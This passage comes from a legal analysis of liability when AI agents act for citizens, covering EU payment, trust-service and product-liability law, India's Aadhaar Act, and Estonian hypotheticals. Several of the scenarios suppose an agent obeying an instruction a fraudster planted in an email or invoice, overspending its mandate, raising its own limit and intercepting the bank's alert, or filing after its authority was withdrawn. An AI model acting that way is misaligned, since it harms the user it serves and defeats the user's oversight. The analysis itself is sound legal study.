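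Suppose Mari asks a qualified provider at 9:00 on Monday to revoke her certificates. The provider has until 9:00 on Tuesday to publish the revocation but doesn't do so until Wednesday. If her agent signs a loan at 18:00 on Tuesday, after the deadline, eIDAS presumes that the provider was negligent. Mari would still have to prove the damage and that the late revocation caused it. If the agent instead signs the loan on Monday evening, before the deadline, the provider's lateness did not cause her loss, and she would have to argue with the lender over whether the signature was hers.

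Providers can limit their liability by telling customers in advance about restrictions on using the service, as long as third parties can recognise those restrictions. An attestation could state, for instance, that Mari's agent may pay no more than €300. A shop that accepted the attestation for a €1,000 payment couldn't claim the difference from the provider.

### The bank

The EU's current payment rules come from PSD2, a 2015 directive. A new Payment Services Regulation is close to adoption. The Council adopted its position on 29 October 2026 by 27 votes to none, but Parliament still had to vote, as *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explained a few days later. The law firm Osborne Clarke finds that PSD2 still covers payments by agents and that the EU has no special regime for them.

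PSD2 allocates the loss roughly as follows:

1. If the payer consented in the form agreed with the bank, the payment is authorised and the payer bears it.
2. If she didn't consent, the bank must refund her by the end of the next business day, unless it has reason to suspect her of fraud.
3. The payer bears the loss if she acted fraudulently, or broke her security duties intentionally or through gross negligence. After an ordinary theft she pays at most €50.
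4. If the bank failed to require strong authentication (at least two independent proofs, such as a phone and a PIN), she pays nothing unless she acted fraudulently.

The bank has to prove that it authenticated the payment and recorded it correctly. A record that the right PIN was entered doesn't necessarily prove that the payer consented, or that she was grossly negligent.

Suppose Mari gives the agent her banking PIN and tells it to pay at most €300, but it pays €500. The bank could argue that she consented to the payment by handing over the means of approving it. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, gives a similar example of a user who sets an agent a budget of £100 a month. The user hasn't approved any particular payment, so it is unclear which payments are unauthorised. Even if Mari wins on consent, she could still lose at step 3 because she shared the PIN, so lending the agent her credential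 leaves her with a good chance of losing either way.

Mari would be much better off if the agent had a separate payment credential with a €300 limit at the bank. Under the April 2026 compromise text of the new regulation, published by the Council of the EU, banks must let customers set a limit for each payment instrument and must refuse any payment above it. If someone raises a limit remotely, the increase normally takes effect only after four hours, and the bank must notify the customer immediately. This would give Mari some time to stop an agent that had raised its own limit, if the agent couldn't intercept the notice.

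The new regulation also treats a payment that a fraudster starts or changes as unauthorised and makes the payment provider liable for the full amount, according to the European Parliament's *Payment services deal*. It isn't obvious whether this covers planted instructions. If a fraudster hides a new account number in an invoice and the agent pays into that account, one could say that the fraudster started the payment, or that Mari's own software did. The regulation also provides refunds when someone tricks the customer by impersonating the bank, but on a literal reading this doesn't cover a fraudster who deceives only her agent.

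The provider must still refund the payer, but it will be able to delay the refund for up to 15 business days if it has objective reasons to suspect the payer of fraud, as Freshfields explains. Agents may make such suspicions more common, since a payer can easily blame an agent and the claim is hard to check. Osborne Clarke expects disputes to focus on whether the user approved the particular payee, amount and timing, and whether anyone can prove that approval.

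Mari also has to report a problem promptly. In *Veracash*, a 2025 case before the EU's Court of Justice, a customer reported a series of cash withdrawals nearly two months after the first. The court held that customers can lose their refund for a payment if they intentionally or through gross negligence delay reporting it, even if they report it within the 13-month limit. No court seems to have decided whether it is grossly negligent to let an agent manage the inbox that receives the bank's alerts.

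If an agent's developer is a regulated payment provider, it is clearer who can claim from whom. Ashurst asks whether the company behind an agent needs authorisation as a payment initiation provider, a firm that starts payments from a customer's bank account. If it does, the bank refunds the customer first and can then recover the money from the company if it was responsible. The compromise text also forbids such firms from changing the amount or payee.

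The UK might share the losses more widely. Its current rules on payment scams require the sending provider to reimburse most victims up to £85,000, and the receiving provider to pay half of that reimbursement. Freshfields (2026) suggests that regulators could use a similar split for agents. In July 2026, the government asked whether the existing rules on consent and liability work for agent payments, according to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* (2026).

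### The receiving service

A shop that accepts orders from agents can lose a sale it thought was final. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) points out that a customer who regrets a purchase can plausibly claim that the agent exceeded its authority, because users often describe the agent's task imprecisely. A large shop can make the payment platform bear this risk by contract, but a small one usually lacks the bargaining power.

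The tax board can't shift its risk by contract, but it has more control than a shop. It decides which credentials to accept, what its forms do and whether to check mandates. If Mari's mandate is in a register that the board consults, the board should know its limits. Under the Civil Code Act, a party that knew or should have known of a limit can't rely on authority beyond it. (A tax return is an act under public law, so these rules apply to it indirectly at most.)

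The Portuguese tax office would have a better excuse if it had no access to the register, because it would be hard to say that it should have known about a mandate it couldn't read. But if it sees an agent code and accepts the request without being able to check the mandate, it has chosen to take a risk it could have avoided by refusing.

The tax board could also catch some wrong refund accounts by comparing names. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer and warn the payer if it doesn't. Organisations that send payments in batches may opt out. If the board opted out and sent Mari's refund to an account in another name, its position would be even weaker.

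### The agent's developer

Mari's most natural claim against the developer is under their contract. EU consumer law requires digital services to do what the contract promises and what consumers can reasonably expect. This rule also covers many services that people receive in exchange for personal data instead of money. If the agent does not meet the required standard, she can ask the developer to fix it, reduce the price or end the contract. National law determines whether she also gets damages. Under Estonian law, a party that breaches a contract must show that it had a valid excuse.

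A citizen who sues the developer for breach of contract would first have to prove the breach. A developer that advertises its agent as able to respect spending limits breaches the contract when the agent ignores one. It is much less clear whether the developer is in breach when the agent follows a planted instruction that every other agent on the market would also have followed. A developer may also try to exclude liability in its terms of use, though courts can strike down unfair terms in consumer contracts.

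The EU's new Product Liability Directive is less useful here than its name suggests. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and it expressly covers software, including AI systems. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was negligent. Courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes either excessively hard to prove.

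However, the directive covers only death and injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that the owner doesn't use professionally. It excludes pure financial loss, meaning loss of money that doesn't result from one of these. Mari may therefore have a claim under the directive if a defective agent deletes her family photos, but she has none if it sends her €1,200 refund to a stranger. The directive also excludes free and open-source software that its developers supply outside a commercial activity, so it wouldn't cover a volunteer's toolkit.

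The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have made fault-based claims easier to prove, and could have applied to financial losses where national law compensates them. But Mari would probably have gained little. The directive's rules on disclosing evidence covered only high-risk AI systems, and her tax agent is not one. For other systems, courts would have presumed a causal link only if they considered it excessively difficult for the victim to prove one, and she would still have had to prove the developer's fault.

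If an agent sends a citizen's tax data to someone who shouldn't have it, she can claim compensation under the EU's data protection law from the company responsible for the processing. That is a better route for leaked data than product liability, which doesn't cover privacy violations as such.

When Mari runs free software on her own laptop, she may have no contract and nobody to sue. The receiving service's checks are then almost her only protection.

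### India: penalties, but little compensation

The Aadhaar Act is clearer about punishing misuse than about compensating victims. Impersonating someone by giving false demographic or biometric information carries up to three years in prison, a fine of up to ₹10,000, or both. The penalties are similar for collecting identity information while pretending to have permission and for disclosing it without permission, but companies can be fined up to ₹100,000. Breaking into the central database carries up to ten years in prison.

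A 2019 amendment added civil penalties for organisations in the Aadhaar system, such as banks that run identity checks. An organisation that breaks the Act or UIDAI's rules can owe up to ₹10 million for each violation, plus up to ₹1 million for each day the violation continues. These are the Act's largest financial penalties, but they don't automatically apply to the developer of Asha's agent, who may have no role in the system. They also don't compensate victims, so Asha could still be left with the debt even if her bank is fined.

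Criminal law is poorly suited to cases where an agent exceeds its authority. If Asha gives her agent a one-time code and it opens the wrong account, nobody may have had the dishonest intent that credential-misuse offences usually require. India's Information Technology Act, for example, punishes using another person's password or electronic signature only if the use is fraudulent or dishonest. Criminal law is better suited to prosecuting a fraudster who plants instructions for the agent, if the police can identify them.

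For bank losses, a 2017 Reserve Bank of India circular helped victims more, unless they had shared their credentials. A customer who caused a loss through negligence, such as sharing payment credentials, bore it until she reported it to the bank. The bank bore any loss after that. If Asha gave her codes to an agent that misused them, she would have the same problem as Mari.

### Three versions of Mari's case

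The outcomes below assume that the tax board accepts agent codes, that Mari's agent has its own credential, and that her mandate is in a register the board can consult. They follow from what seems to be the most defensible reading of the existing rules, but they are not predictions of what an Estonian court would decide.

#### The tax board ignored the mandate

Mari's mandate forbids changes to the refund account. A fraudster persuades the agent by email to change it, and because of a programming error, the board accepts the change and sends €1,200 to the fraudster.

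The board should bear the loss and pay Mari her refund again. It could see that an agent was acting and that the mandate didn't cover the change. Even if a mandate that names software has no effect in civil law, the board could still tell from it what Mari had not agreed to. The board can then try to recover the money from the fraudster.

The mandate would be pointless if the board could treat everything done under the agent code as Mari's own act because the code belongs to her. That argument also fails under the logic of UNCITRAL's optional rule, since the board had reason to know that she didn't expect the change. The argument would be stronger if Mari had seen the agent obey a similar email the week before and kept using it. A court might then reduce what she recovers.

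If the agent had used Mari's own Smart-ID, she would probably have borne the loss. The board would have seen an ordinary change by the account's owner, and Mari would have had to look for the fraudster herself.

#### The agent claimed a false deduction

The agent claims a deduction that Mari isn't entitled to, which lowers her tax by €400. Her mandate allows it to submit the return, and the tax board has no reason to suspect a mistake.

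Mari has to pay the €400, plus any interest, because the board relied on a return she had authorised. It doesn't matter that she never saw the deduction. UNCITRAL's model law applies the same principle to contracts, where using an automated system does not by itself excuse breaking a rule.

Mari owed the €400 in tax from the beginning, so her loss is the interest, any penalty and perhaps an accountant's fee for correcting the return. She could claim these from a commercial developer if the agent fell short of what the contract promised. The amounts may be too small to justify a lawsuit, so developers could make many such mistakes without paying for them. A penalty that depends on her own fault would raise the harder question of how carefully a person has to check an agent's work.

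#### The agent filed after Mari had withdrawn its authority

Mari withdraws the mandate in the register at 10:00, but the board still accepts the agent's return at 10:30 because its saved copy of the mandate's status is out of date. The return leaves out a deduction, which costs her €250.

The return shouldn't bind her. She granted and withdrew the mandate through the register, so the rule protecting parties who rely on an earlier announcement no longer covers the board. The board also chose to save the status for a day instead of checking it. But a declaration normally takes effect when it reaches the other party, so the board could argue that the withdrawal reached it only when it downloaded the new status, and a court could accept either view.

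If Mari had told the agent to stop but had not changed the register, the board could rely on the mandate and she would have to correct the return herself.

If the agent filed the return on 30 April and Mari has it declared void, she may have missed the deadline. Under the Civil Code Act, a one-sided act done without authority is void, but the principal can sometimes approve it afterwards if the recipient should have known about the missing authority and didn't object. The tax board should likewise let Mari approve the return afterwards, so that she can keep the filing date and correct the deduction.

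| Dispute | What Mari has to prove | What the other side has to prove | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverted refund | The mandate's limits, and that the board could see them | That she approved the change or contributed to the loss | Whether the agent's acts count as her own |
| False deduction | Against the developer: the breach and her costs | The developer: a valid excuse | How carefully she had to check the return |
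| Filing after withdrawal | The time of her withdrawal | That the board could still rely on the mandate | When a withdrawal in a register takes effect |

In all three disputes, the best evidence is a log that identifies the agent, the mandate and the time. The tax board and the developer hold most of these records, so rejecting Mari's claim because she can't produce them would be unfair. A court could instead draw conclusions against the party that should have kept the record and didn't.

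### Is existing law enough?

UNCITRAL assumes that existing law can deal with unexpected acts by automated systems. According to its guide, a separate rule could even do harm if it interfered with basic concepts of national law, so UNCITRAL made its own rule optional. The three disputes support this view up to a point. None required legal personality for agents or a new theory of responsibility, and they were resolved mostly under old rules about what a party knew or should have known.

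Those rules work well only when the agent and its mandate are visible to the receiving service. With a borrowed login, they tend to leave the loss with the person who shared the PIN, no matter how small the task was or how little that person understood the risk. They also leave no one to compensate people for financial losses caused by free software. Pinsent Masons argues that regulators will need new rules for agent payments on liability, authentication, fraud and consumer protection. One possibility it describes is to split authorisation into stages, starting with whether the user authorised the agent to act within certain limits.

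A full liability code for AI agents seems premature while there are hardly any court decisions. Estonia could instead add a few short rules to its agent code bill. If an agent acts outside a mandate that the service could have checked, the act should not bind the user, and the service should bear the loss. Withdrawal of a mandate should take effect when the register records it. The service should carry these risks because it can prevent them with a check that costs very little, while the user can't make it check.

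The bill could also cap what users owe when someone misuses an agent's credential, as Norway does for electronic signatures and PSD2 does for stolen cards. The cap should be low for people who register an agent and give it a narrow mandate, and should not apply to those who give the agent their own PIN when a safer credential is available. This would give people a financial reason to use the agent code, which they may not otherwise bother to do.
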